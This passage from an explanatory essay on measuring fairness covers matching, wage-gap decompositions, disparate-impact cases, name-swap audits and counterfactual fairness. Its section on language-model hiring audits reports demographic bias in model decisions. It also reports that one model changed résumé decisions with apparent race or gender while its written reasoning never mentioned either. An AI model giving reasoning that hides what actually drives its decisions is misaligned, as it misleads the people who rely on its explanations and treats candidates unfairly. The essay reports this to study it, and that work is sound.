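The matched gap could mislead an auditor here too. The original model had a matched gap near zero but misclassified many of the smaller group's 100 non-comparable members. The new threshold made predictions for that group considerably more accurate. Wang and colleagues suggest it may be better to build separate models for regions where the groups differ, though they accept this will not always be feasible.

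### How much overlap was there?

Wang and colleagues had also planned to compare men with women in the German credit data and Black with White people in the Adult dataset. They dropped both comparisons because the two groups' propensity scores overlapped little or not at all. The models that produced these scores had an F1 score of 1.00 for each group. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, so 1.00 means no mistakes.

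That result probably comes from overfitting, in which a model memorizes the people it learned from instead of finding a pattern that applies to others. These random forests had no limit on tree depth, so they could keep dividing the data until almost every person had a separate branch. Such a model can score close to 1.00 on its own training data even when the labels are random. If the result held for new applicants, a bank could tell without error whether a customer was a man or a woman from details such as age, job, housing, savings and loan size, which is hard to believe.

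The paper's appendix describes cross-validation, which tests a model on people it has not seen, for the models that predict ventilation and re-arrest but not for the propensity models. One of the most important features in the Adult propensity model was a survey weight, the number of Americans each record represents. It takes so many different values that a decision tree can use it almost as an identification number.

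Simpler models separated the groups much less accurately. On COMPAS, a random forest identified race with F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.97, while logistic regression, which cannot memorize individuals in the same way, scored only 0.60 and 0.67. Part of the difference could reflect real patterns that a forest can detect and logistic regression misses. But if the forest was overfitting, it would have pushed the two groups' scores apart and hidden some genuine counterparts in the datasets that Wang and colleagues kept.

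The earlier study also suggests that matching can work on Adult. Before matching, women's and men's average propensity scores were more than three standard deviations apart, yet Khademi and colleagues found male matches for 13,330 women. In one version, they used only 4,922 different men, matching some of them to more than one woman. This shows that many people can be comparable even when the group averages are far apart, but the comparison was by sex, so it doesn't establish how much overlap there is by race.

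The number of pairs in the two remaining datasets can be estimated from the reported accuracy. Among Black intensive-care patients, the model was right for 73.7% of counterparts, 68.5% of the others and 70.0% overall. The share with a counterpart must therefore be about

(70.0 − 68.5) ÷ (73.7 − 68.5) = 0.29

That is roughly 290 pairs, which would include 29% of the Black patients but only 3% of the White ones. On COMPAS, the same calculation for White defendants gives about 500 pairs, which would include 14% of the White defendants and 10% of the Black ones. These figures are rough because the published accuracies are rounded averages over five rounds.

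### Small samples and the t-test

A gap between two averages is never negative once its sign is dropped, so random variation makes it look larger on average when the true gap is zero. The appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper gives the formula. For groups of N₀ and N₁ people whose outcomes have standard deviation σ,

expected gap with no true difference = √(2/π) × σ × √(1/N₀ + 1/N₁)

Lender 1 gives every middle scorer a 50% chance of a loan. But an auditor who saw only its final decisions would find, on average, a gap of about 9 points between the approval rates of the 40 middle scorers in A and the 40 in B. With 4,000 in each group, the average gap would be below 1 point. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that several common summaries of performance differences across groups have the same upward bias, which could lead developers to sacrifice more accuracy than necessary.

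Counterparts are always a smaller sample than the whole population, so this effect makes the pattern that Wang and colleagues found more likely to appear. Their invented data give an idea of its size. The 50 pairs were near-copies of each other and the original model did not favor either group among them, but the matched gap still averaged 0.038. In the intensive-care test, each round had only about 57 pairs, and the matched gap averaged 0.058, compared with 0.035 for the whole population. The two tasks differ, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but the intensive-care result is weak evidence that counterparts fare worse than the population as a whole.

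The error rates are even less reliable because they are based on only some of the counterparts. Among matched Black patients who received supplemental oxygen, the model's true positive rate averaged 8%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Four rounds at zero and one at 40% would give those figures.

Noise alone could hardly produce the 0.442 gap on COMPAS, but the number is hard to reconcile with others in the paper. The reported accuracy and error rates imply that the model predicted re-arrest for about 21% of matched Black defendants and 20% of matched White defendants. The gap uses predicted probabilities instead of final predictions, and it may count the difference twice, once for re-arrest and once for no re-arrest. Even then, average predicted risk would have to differ by 22 points between the groups, while the share above the threshold differed by only about one point. The accuracy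 figures for White defendants without counterparts cannot all be right. Overall accuracy is reported as 67.2%, but it should fall between the accuracy for those not re-arrested (65.4%) and the accuracy for those re-arrested (42.1%).

The error rates suggest that the COMPAS model works differently for the two sets of counterparts. It wrongly flagged 20% of Black and 8% of White defendants who were not re-arrested, and correctly flagged 27% of Black and 70% of White defendants who were. It made both kinds of mistakes more often about Black defendants, which is a serious problem, but not the same as consistently rating them as more dangerous than their counterparts.

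The t-test partly answers the objection about noise. A p-value below 0.001 means that an average difference this large within pairs would rarely arise by chance if the true average were zero, provided the pairs are independent. A real difference in predictions therefore seems likely in the intensive-care data. But the test does not compare 0.058 with 0.035, so it cannot show that the gap is larger among counterparts. It also does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter, and a high p-value from a few dozen pairs would be poor evidence of fairness.

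The test also cannot identify race as the cause, because partners may still differ in ways that the records omit or to which the learned distance gives little weight. To address this, Khademi and colleagues asked how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn their results. For one of their estimates on the Adult dataset, the factor would have to make one partner's odds of being a woman 4.5 times the other's, which they considered fairly reassuring.

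Khademi and colleagues tested their matched results for significance in 2019, although Wang and colleagues present such testing as something existing fairness methods lacked. An auditor can also test for significance without matching. *Fairmetrics* (2025), an R package, reports confidence intervals for ordinary group metrics. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues also recommend reporting uncertainty in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023). They warn that standard measures of calibration error depend on sample size, so comparing a small group with a large one can be misleading.

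### Matching by predicted outcome

In *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025), Peng, Yang and colleagues also propose testing fairness on matched people but reach almost the opposite conclusion about who suffers discrimination. They used six datasets, including Adult, COMPAS and German credit, with eight combinations of dataset and protected trait. For each combination, they trained a model on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times.

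When Peng and colleagues measured fairness on only the matched part of the test data, the statistical parity gap was zero in all eight combinations. For sex in the Adult dataset, the gap was 19 percentage points in the full test set and zero among the 19% of people they matched, while the gap in true positive rates fell from 23 points to 3. Across the eight combinations, matching changed accuracy by an average of 1%. They conclude that fairness scores are far more sensitive than accuracy to the choice of test data.

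Eight gaps of exactly zero are suspicious. The published pseudocode appears to train the "propensity" model on the outcome, such as income, rather than on group membership. If the method then pairs people with similar predicted outcomes, it will find little difference between their predictions, however the model treats them. If a model unfairly gave someone in B a low prediction, the method would pair them with someone in A who had the same low prediction, so the pair would look fair.

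This may also explain why the two papers disagree sharply on the same data, though both call their method propensity score matching. Wang and colleagues found no usable overlap by race in Adult, while Peng and colleagues matched 19% of the test set. On COMPAS, Wang and colleagues found a larger racial gap after matching, and Peng and colleagues found none.

Peng and colleagues regard matched people as safe from discrimination and unmatched people as its likely victims. Their correction method, FairMatch, therefore changes decisions only for people without a match. It searches for the smallest threshold changes, separate for each group, that make the groups' unmatched scores statistically indistinguishable. With a logistic regression model, FairMatch reduced the racial parity gap on COMPAS from 20 points to 3 and lowered accuracy from 66% to 65%. On the Bank data, the gap between age groups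 stayed at 11 points and accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

In the loan example, Lender 1 treats middle scorers identically, so a method like FairMatch would leave them alone and bring A's high scorers and B's low scorers toward the same approval rate. This correction makes sense if B's low scores result from discrimination. If the scores are accurate, it removes a difference in treatment that the applicants' chances of repaying would justify.

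Peng and colleagues also suggest reporting a curve instead of a single fairness score, to show how the result changes as the auditor adds more unmatched people to the test data. The curve is useful whether or not unmatched people should count, provided the pairs are well matched.

### Matching on a single trait

*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* matches people on just one characteristic per dataset, which avoids much of the uncertainty about which characteristics to use. It uses education for Adult, prior offenses for COMPAS, credit history for German credit and a physical health score for a survey of medical spending. A simple model turns this "fair" feature into a score, and the method pairs each member of the smaller group with the person in the other group whose score is nearest. The fairness measure is the average ratio between the paired people's predictions, where 1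 means equal treatment.

The paper was inspired by the Apple Card controversy, in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak reported receiving ten times his wife's credit limit despite their similar finances. Comparing people on a single feature is easy to explain and lets anyone see what the auditor treated as legitimate. But it also ignores a great deal, since two defendants with three prior offenses each may have committed very different crimes.

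The method sets no limit on how far apart partners may be, so everyone in the smaller group gets one. In the loan example, B's low scorers would be paired with A's middle scorers. Under Lender 1, the ratio would be 1 for the 40 middle scorers in B and 10% ÷ 50% = 0.2 for the 60 low scorers, averaging 0.52. The framework takes its benchmark from the American 80% rule, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Lender 1 would therefore fail badly even though it treats actual counterparts identically.

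Averaging ratios causes another problem. If one person in B has half the chance that their partner in A has, and another has twice their partner's chance, the average ratio is 1.25. That looks like favoritism toward B, even though the two disparities have the same ratio in opposite directions.

The framework combines this matched measure with seven others, including some that compare whole groups, and lets people with different priorities choose how much weight each receives during training. A COMPAS case study hypothetically assigns a matched measure to public safety advocates and group measures to civil rights organizations and social workers. Giving all the fairness weight to the matched measure produced a ratio of 0.83 with 94.25% accuracy, while giving it all to the civil rights organizations' measure produced a ratio of 0.95 with 96.1% accuracy.

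Those accuracy figures look too high. Without any fairness requirement, the model was right about 96.64% of defendants, whereas Peng and colleagues' models reached 66% to 68% on a COMPAS dataset of the same size. The framework's model probably had access to information that revealed the outcome, such as a record of the later arrest. Fairness requirements may therefore affect accuracy on COMPAS quite differently for a model without such information. On Adult, where the starting accuracy was a more ordinary 84.89%, stronger fairness requirements also reduced accuracy, mostly at the higher settings.

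Improving the matched measure usually made the group measure worse, and vice versa, so neither could replace the other. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) found something similar without using matching. When it ranked recommendation models from most to least fair, no measure of individual fairness consistently gave a ranking equivalent to that of any group measure, and some pairs of measures gave very different rankings.

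## What is lost when people without a counterpart are left out?

Some short algebra gives the exact difference between a matched measure and a whole-group measure, and splits that difference between the two groups.

### Splitting the gap

Suppose a share u_A of group A has no counterpart in group B. Let m_A be the average outcome among A's matched members and n_A the average among its unmatched members. The average for all of A is then

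(1 − u_A) m_A + u_A n_A = m_A + u_A (n_A − m_A)

Group B has an average of the same form, and subtracting it from A's gives

total gap = (m_A − m_B) + u_A (n_A − m_A) − u_B (n_B − m_B)

Here m_A − m_B is the matched gap. The rest is an unmatched part for each group, equal to the share of the group that has no counterpart times the difference between the averages of its unmatched and matched members. Each unmatched part measures how far the group's average moves when its unmatched members are added to the matched ones, so it never compares someone in A with someone in B.

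In the loan example, 60% of each group has no counterpart. For Lender 1, in percentage points,

48 = (50 − 50) + 0.6 × (90 − 50) − 0.6 × (10 − 50) = 0 + 24 + 24

and for Lender 2,

0 = (25 − 70) + 0.6 × (50 − 25) − 0.6 × (20 − 70) = −45 + 15 + 30

Neither the total gap nor the matched gap is enough to describe either lender. Lender 1's matched gap of zero does not show that A gets almost three times as many loans as B. Lender 2's total gap of zero does not show how it treats middle scorers, and its matched gap of −45 would wrongly suggest that B does much better overall.

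There are other ways to divide the same total. The earlier split of Lender 2's gap into −18 and 18 points multiplied the matched gap by 40%, the share of each group it applies to. The version here counts the matched gap in full and compares everyone else with the middle scorers in their own group. An auditor could therefore correctly say that non-comparable applicants add 18 points to Lender 2's gap under the first method or 45 under the second.

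The parts also depend on one another. If Lender 2 raised the approval rate of B's middle scorers by 10 points, the matched gap would go from −45 to −55, and B's unmatched part would rise from 30 to 36 even though nothing had changed for B's low scorers.

### Workers with no counterpart

The economist Hugo Ñopo developed this decomposition to study pay. Since the 1970s, economists had mostly split wage gaps with the Blinder-Oaxaca method, which fits a pay equation to each group and uses it to predict what members of the other group would earn. If a group has no workers of a certain kind, its equation still predicts pay for that kind, based on other workers. *Matching as a Tool to Decompose Wage Gaps* (Ñopo, 2008) compares only men and women who match, and accounts for unmatched men and unmatched women in two separate parts of the gap.

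Ñopo's full version has four parts, because it also divides the matched gap in two. If x stands for a combination of characteristics that both groups share,

composition = Σₓ (share of matched men at x − share of matched women at x) × men's average at x

unexplained = Σₓ (share of matched women at x) × (men's average at x − women's average at x)

The loan example has only one band in the overlap, so its composition part is zero. In the Berkeley data, everyone has a counterpart, and the men's admission rate across the six majors was about 14 points higher than the women's. If the men had applied to those majors in the same proportions as the women, about 30% of them would have been admitted, the same as the women's actual rate. By this calculation, composition accounts for the entire gap, but the result depends on whose proportions the auditor uses. If the women had applied in the men's proportions,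 their admission rate would have been about 7 points higher than the men's.

Ñopo applied the method to workers in Lima between 1986 and 2000, matching them on age, education, marital status and whether they were born in the city. *The Gender Wage Gap in Peru 1986-2000* (Ñopo, 2004) reports that 30% of working women and 23% of working men had no match of the opposite sex. Men earned 45% more per hour than women on average. In the 2004 working paper that preceded the 2008 article, 11 points of that gap come from people without a match, 6 come from composition, and the characteristics do not explain the other 28.

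When Ñopo also took account of people's jobs, the unmatched men included highly educated men with more than ten years in management, and the unmatched women included married migrants with little or no schooling. Unmatched men earned considerably more than other men. Unmatched women earned less than other women, but this contributed little to the gap. Ñopo interprets the unmatched men's part of the gap as a sign of unequal access to the characteristics that employers reward, while the unexplained part is closer to unequal pay for similar workers. Together these two parts made up more than 80% of the gap in every year, for almost every set of characteristics. Comparing only matched workers would have revealed the 28 points but not the absence of women from senior jobs.

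Later studies show that the effect of leaving people out varies widely. *Advancing Distribution Decomposition Methods Beyond Common Supports* (Modenesi, 2024) extended the method from averages to whole distributions and applied it to the wealth of Black and white American households. About 10% of households had no counterpart. Some Black households, but no white ones, had average lifetime earnings close to zero, and many white households earned more than any Black household. The households without a counterpart accounted for between 3% and 19% of the wealth gap, depending on the level of wealth. Standard methods either delete such households or give them almost no weight.

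In Rio de Janeiro, by contrast, *Detailed Gender Wage Gap Decompositions* (Fogel and Modenesi, 2024) found that almost all of a 16.7% wage gap came from employers paying men and women differently for similar skills and tasks, so leaving out unmatched workers would have changed little. The paper also points out that the problem grows with each characteristic added, because it becomes harder to find someone who matches on all of them.

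### A different population

Critics of matching can argue that discrimination itself may leave people without a counterpart. Imagine a company that pays its managers twice as much as its clerks and never promotes anyone from group B. Half of group A are managers, and everyone else in both groups is a clerk. The clerks all earn the same, so the matched gap is zero. The effect of the promotion policy appears only among A's unmatched members, the managers, so an auditor who discards them will not see it. An employer that separates the two groups more completely also leaves fewer people to compare.

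Even where nobody has discriminated, restricting the comparison to people with counterparts changes whom the result describes. Strittmatter and Wunsch (2021), in *The Gender Pay Gap Revisited with Big Data*, used Swiss records covering about 1.5 million employees after exclusions. In the private sector, 89% of women lacked a comparable man on at least one recorded factor, compared with 70% in the public sector. A comparison that required a match on every factor would therefore describe only about one in nine women in the private sector.

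Strittmatter and Wunsch found that requiring comparability lowered estimates of the unexplained pay gap by 6% to 50%. The estimates without this requirement may have relied on bad predictions for women who had no male counterpart, or employers may treat the women who remain in the comparison better than those who are excluded. Researchers cannot fully separate these explanations because nobody observes what a comparable man would have earned. As a compromise, Strittmatter and Wunsch recommend requiring a match on the most important factors and using propensity scores for the rest, so that the sample stays reasonably representative.

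Another option is to keep everyone in the calculation. Flachaire and Picard (2025), in *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, study a method that the economist David Neumark proposed in 1988. It compares each person's outcome with a reference outcome, which mixes what the two groups would receive for the same characteristics:

reference = e(x) × A's outcome at x + (1 − e(x)) × B's outcome at x

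The weight e(x) is the propensity score for belonging to A. It is one half for middle scorers and 1 for high scorers. The reference for high scorers is therefore whatever A's high scorers receive, and the method needs no estimate of how the lender would treat high scorers in B.

However, since non-comparable people serve as their own reference, their difference from it is always zero, and the method counts their treatment as fully explained. This is how the earlier split for Lender 2 arrived at an unexplained part of −18 points. Flachaire and Picard confirm that limited overlap tends to shrink the unexplained part under this method. It also shrinks if a researcher includes characteristics that are related to group membership but irrelevant to pay, so they warn strongly against including them.

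### When matching hides discrimination

Irrelevant characteristics can cause problems under any method. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) discusses two opposite mistakes. Omitted-variable bias arises when an analyst fails to adjust for something that legitimately affects a decision, and included-variable bias arises from adjusting for something that should not count, which makes an unjustified disparity look justified.

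The paper's main illustration is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma for promotion. Diplomas had little to do with how well workers did the jobs, and Black workers were less likely to have one. A supplement to a later version of the paper, *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turns the case into a small model. Half the workers are Black and half are white, and half have a diploma. Experience, E, is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group. Only workers with a diploma can be promoted, with probability E.

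Suppose 70% of the white workers and 30% of the Black workers have diplomas. An analyst who compares workers with the same experience and diploma status finds no gap in promotion rates, because the company never looks at race. An analyst who compares workers with the same experience alone finds that 35% of white workers and 15% of Black workers get promotions. Both calculations are correct. The company applies its diploma rule evenly, but the rule is unnecessary and leaves Black workers with a promotion rate 20 percentage points lower than white workers.

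The variables an auditor matches on can also eliminate counterparts altogether. Comparing applicants with middle credit scores was enough to expose the bank that judged applicants only by zip code. If the auditor had matched on zip code as well as credit score, no applicant would have had a counterpart, so the matched gap would not have shown the discrimination.

Jung and colleagues tested how much this matters using 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. Officers may frisk a stopped pedestrian if they believe the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians, so the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for both minorities as for white pedestrians. After the researchers adjusted for everything officers had recorded before the frisk, that ratio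 fell to about 1.2.

They then adjusted for risk alone. Using frisks from the first two years, they estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon, and in the last two years they compared people whose estimated chances were equal. The odds of a frisk were now about twice as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians as for white ones. This is more than the raw difference, because the white pedestrians whom officers stopped were more likely to be armed (2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians). The full set of controls had hidden much of the disparity because it included details such as "furtive movements", which were related to race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon.

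The researchers also adjusted for location, because differences in policing between places might have justified some of the disparity. The odds stayed at about 2.0 for Black pedestrians and fell from 1.9 to 1.6 for Hispanic pedestrians. The disparities also remained when the researchers allowed for an unrecorded factor that could triple both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. However, the study covers only people whom officers had already stopped, so it misses part of the harm if officers stop minorities on weaker evidence, as the weapon rates suggest.

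Adjusting for risk makes the choice of characteristics easier to defend, but it doesn't create matches where there were none. In the loan example, high scorers have an 83% chance of repaying and nobody in B has the same chance, so the high scorers still have no counterpart. Which group fares worse can also still depend on the population the analyst averages over. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but the pattern reversed at high risk.

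Health researchers have also had to decide what to adjust for. In its 2003 report *Unequal Treatment*, the US Institute of Medicine defined a disparity as a racial or ethnic difference in the quality of care that is not due to clinical need, patients' preferences or access-related factors. In 2006 the health economist Thomas McGuire and colleagues turned this definition into a statistical method. It adjusts for health, because sicker people should get more care, but not for income or education. If a minority gets less care because it is poorer, the difference counts as part of the disparity.

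Suppose two groups, A and B, are equally ill. Patients with high incomes see a doctor six times a year, and patients with low incomes four times. Three-quarters of A have high incomes, compared with a quarter of B, so A averages 5.5 visits and B averages 4.5. Matching patients only on illness gives a disparity of one visit a year. Matching them on income as well would reduce it to zero, even though B's patients are just as ill and still see a doctor less often on average.

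Someone judging an individual doctor might reasonably match patients on income, since the doctor doesn't set their wages, but someone judging a health system probably should not. The definition's phrase about access can also be disputed, because insurance affects access and depends heavily on income.

### The Harvard applicant pool

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the plaintiffs accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. Each side had an economist as its expert: Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University for the plaintiffs and David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, for Harvard. Both analyzed the same six years of applications, but they disagreed over which people to compare and which characteristics to adjust for.

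Arcidiacono left out recruited athletes, children of alumni, children of faculty and staff, and applicants on a list of special interest to the dean. These groups made up about 5% of applicants but about 30% of those admitted. He argued that Harvard selected them differently, so including them would obscure how it treated everyone else. In his preferred model, being Asian American lowered an applicant's chance of admission by about one percentage point compared with a similar white applicant, which is a large effect when only about 5% of such applicants get in. Card included these groups and adjusted for their advantages. He estimated an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point, which was not statistically significant.

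Judge Allison Burroughs preferred Card's pool in her 2019 ruling. She reasoned that the special applicants went through the same admissions process and competed for the same places, and that a model could account for their advantages without excluding these applicants. She found that the plaintiffs had not proved intentional discrimination against Asian Americans, and an appeals court agreed in 2020. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 because it found the university's use of race in admissions unlawful, but it did not decide which economist had the better model.

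The excluded applicants were comparable in the sense used in the loan example, because every racial group had some of them. Arcidiacono argued that different standards applied to them. That is a reason to analyze them separately, but a weaker reason to leave them out of the final answer, since each place that goes to an athlete or an alumnus's child is unavailable to other applicants.

The choice of pool cannot account for the whole disagreement. Suppose the effect was −1 point for 95% of Asian American applicants. For the average across all of them to be −0.1, the other 5% would have needed an advantage of about 17 points:

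(0.95 × −1) + (0.05 × 17) = −0.1

Much of the difference therefore came from other choices. The most important was probably whether to adjust for the personal rating, a score that Harvard's staff gave for qualities such as kindness and courage. Asian Americans received lower ratings on average. Card adjusted for the rating, while Arcidiacono left it out because he believed that race had influenced it. If he was right, adjusting for it would introduce included-variable bias. If the ratings reflected real information from essays and references, leaving them out would introduce omitted-variable bias. The admissions data could not settle this, and Burroughs considered models of both kinds.

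### Reporting every part

Defenders of matching can reasonably reply that an overall gap, such as Lender 1's 48 points, cannot show that anyone treated similar people differently. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (Poe and El Mestari, 2023) argues that researchers too readily assume that unequal outcomes result from inaccurate models. If groups differ in the population, an accurate model will reproduce the difference. On this view, bringing back the non-comparable applicants only restores the mixture of "apples" and "oranges" that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

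This reply is right about what can be proved from the total gap, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rest. Poe and El Mestari set aside the question of why groups differ. The cause may be discrimination by someone else, or by the same lender ten years earlier. Strittmatter and Wunsch, who favor strict comparability, likewise say that their measure concerns equal pay for equal work and takes people's earlier choices as given. Discrimination may have shaped those choices at school or at the start of a career.

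Most of the conflict goes away if the auditor publishes all the parts, along with the share of each group that has no counterpart.

| | Total gap | Matched gap | A's unmatched part | B's unmatched part | Share with no counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 48 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 60% of each group |
| Lender 2 | 0 | −45 | 15 | 30 | 60% of each group |

Lender 2 can no longer pass by pointing to its total, nor can Lender 1 present its matched gap as a full account of who gets credit. Ñopo's composition part would also expose the vendor with the hostile advertisement, even though that vendor's matched gap was zero within every credit band. Single figures can mislead in other settings too. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes research by Sariola and colleagues in which resampled hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual metrics,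 while data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

A full report can still mislead if the auditor chooses the categories badly. For example, merging the high and middle bands would move the 24 points in A's unmatched part into Lender 1's matched gap and leave the total at 48. The auditor therefore also has to publish the matching rule, and preferably the results under several reasonable rules.

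The parts also don't identify a cause. Lender 1's figures would be the same whether B's low scores were accurate or reflected years in which banks had refused to open accounts for B. Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence about how people got their scores, which the lending records don't contain. The records also don't show how Lender 1 would treat a high scorer from B. A's unmatched part can't show this either, because it only compares A's high scorers with A's middle scorers.

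## Can a counterpart be created when none can be found?

Lender 1's files contain no high scorer from group B, but an auditor who can submit applications to the lender can create one. The auditor submits a high scorer's file from group A twice, changing the group to B the second time. Kim, Kong and colleagues used the same label swap to test Fairness Through Matching. This method gives every applicant a counterpart, including the 120 who had none, and the auditor doesn't have to search for similar people or choose a distance.

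Lender 1 passes this test for all 200 applicants because it uses only the score. For Lender 2, the test would supply figures that the loan records lack. Suppose Lender 2 would approve 80% of high scorers labeled B and 5% of low scorers labeled A. The same applicant's chance of approval would then be lower with label A than with label B, by 30 percentage points in the high band, 45 in the middle band and 15 in the low band. The average difference over all 200 applicants would be 31.5 points, although Lender 2's statistical parity gap is zero.

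### Audits of employers

The method comes from studies of hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job ads in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) did this on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sending more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest American employers. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues found no significant average gap between men and women, but the gap had a standard deviation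 of 2.7 percentage points across companies, which suggests that some favored men and others women.

An employer would notice the same résumé arriving under two names, so researchers vary the other details at random and compare average outcomes for each name. A language model can process the second version with no memory of the first, so an auditor can see whether the decision about a single candidate changes.

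### Audits of language models

Gao and colleagues gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. Each model answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. The table gives results for five of the models. Gaps are in percentage points, white minus Black.

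| Model | Said yes | Gap | Yes to white name only | Yes to Black name only | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

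GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favored white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names and four had no significant gap. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, by 1.92 points, while most later models favored women. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in training reversed the bias, which is plausible, but they tested only one model from before 2024.

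The average gap also misses differences within pairs. GPT-5.4-mini has almost no average gap, yet it gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, more than GPT-3.5-turbo did. GPT-oss-120b rarely offered interviews, and the counts imply that in about three-fifths of the pairs where anyone got one, only one candidate did. If a name is irrelevant to the job, the two candidates are at distance zero, so each of these pairs violates the Lipschitz condition.

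This instability may not come from race, since replacing one white name with another might change just as many answers. Gao and colleagues report no such comparison. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found something similar in nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. Names had little effect on the facts in a summary, but they affected how favorable the most extreme summaries were. In simulated hiring, this produced instability in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss.

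The wording around a résumé can also change the gaps between groups. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on 111 real résumés from information technology workers. With a simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When they added details such as a company's name, location and culture, the gaps reached 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap, for example, rose from 2 points to 11.

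For three commercial models, asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal activity. They located the patterns that distinguished race and gender, then set them to a neutral midpoint, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points. The test used only 111 résumés from one field, so the sizes of these gaps may not carry over to other jobs, but the results show that a model can pass a simple audit and fail a more realistic one.

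Lending audits have found bias in the opposite direction. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four open models on real mortgage applications, changing whether the property was in a minority or a white neighborhood. Three models denied the minority-neighborhood versions significantly more often, by up to 20.6 percentage points, although the finances were identical. A lender might defend part of this gap by arguing that location affects a house's value, but couldn't make that argument if only a name had changed.

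### What else would have been different?

Editing one field leaves the rest of a person's file as it was. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask instead whether the decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to the other group all along. That person might have gone to a different school or had a different credit history. For someone in group A with characteristics x, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

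P(Ŷ_{G←A}(U) = y | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ_{G←B}(U) = y | X = x, G = A)

for every possible prediction y, and likewise for someone in B. U stands for background factors that the group does not affect, and Ŷ_{G←B} is the prediction the person would have received as a member of B.

Calculating this requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each characteristic depends on the group and on U. The analyst infers the person's U from their actual characteristics, changes the group in the equations, then recalculates everything that depends on the group.

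A causal counterfactual can contradict an audit that changes only the group listed on a form. Suppose a test score equals a person's ability plus a 10-point advantage for members of A, and a college subtracts those 10 points from their scores to estimate ability. An applicant in A who scores 70 gets an estimate of 60. If an auditor changes only the applicant's group to B, the estimate rises to 70, so the college seems to discriminate. But if the same applicant had grown up in B, both the score and the estimate would have been 60, so the college is counterfactually fair.

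Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also like red cars more, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. The insurer ignores race, so changing the race on an application doesn't change the price. Yet some of these customers would have chosen another color, and paid less, if they had been of another race.

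The loan example shows how much a created counterpart depends on the causal model. Under one model, if B's members had belonged to A, all the middle scorers and a third of the low scorers would have been high scorers, and the other low scorers would have been middle scorers. Under a second model, the middle scorers would have stayed where they were and all the low scorers would have been high scorers. Both models turn B's mix of scores into exactly A's, so the loan records fit both equally well. The two models correspond to the two transport maps that gave the earthmover distance of 0.48.

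| | Chance under Lender 1 | Chance if in A, first model | Chance if in A, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle scorers in B | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Low scorers in B | 10% | 63% | 90% |
| All of B | 26% | 74% | 74% |

Lender 1 passes every label swap but violates counterfactual fairness under both models. Which applicants it wrongs depends on the model, since middle scorers lose 40 points under the first and nothing under the second. The average loss is 48 points under both, the same as the statistical parity gap, because both models give B the same scores as A. A counterfactually fair lender would therefore have to satisfy statistical parity here, and the non-comparable applicants would count in full.

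Kusner and colleagues accept that data, even from experiments, generally cannot settle such assumptions, and they recommend treating causal models as provisional. They tested the idea on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from admission test scores and earlier grades. They assumed that an unobserved quantity, "knowledge", affected the test scores and both sets of grades and was independent of race and sex. Predicting from estimated knowledge alone raised the typical error from 0.873 to 0.929, a small loss of accuracy. Leaving out race and sex gave an error of 0.894 but was not counterfactually fair, because the scores depended on race. The researchers checked for counterfactual fairness using students simulated from their assumed model, so the check cannot show that the model was right.

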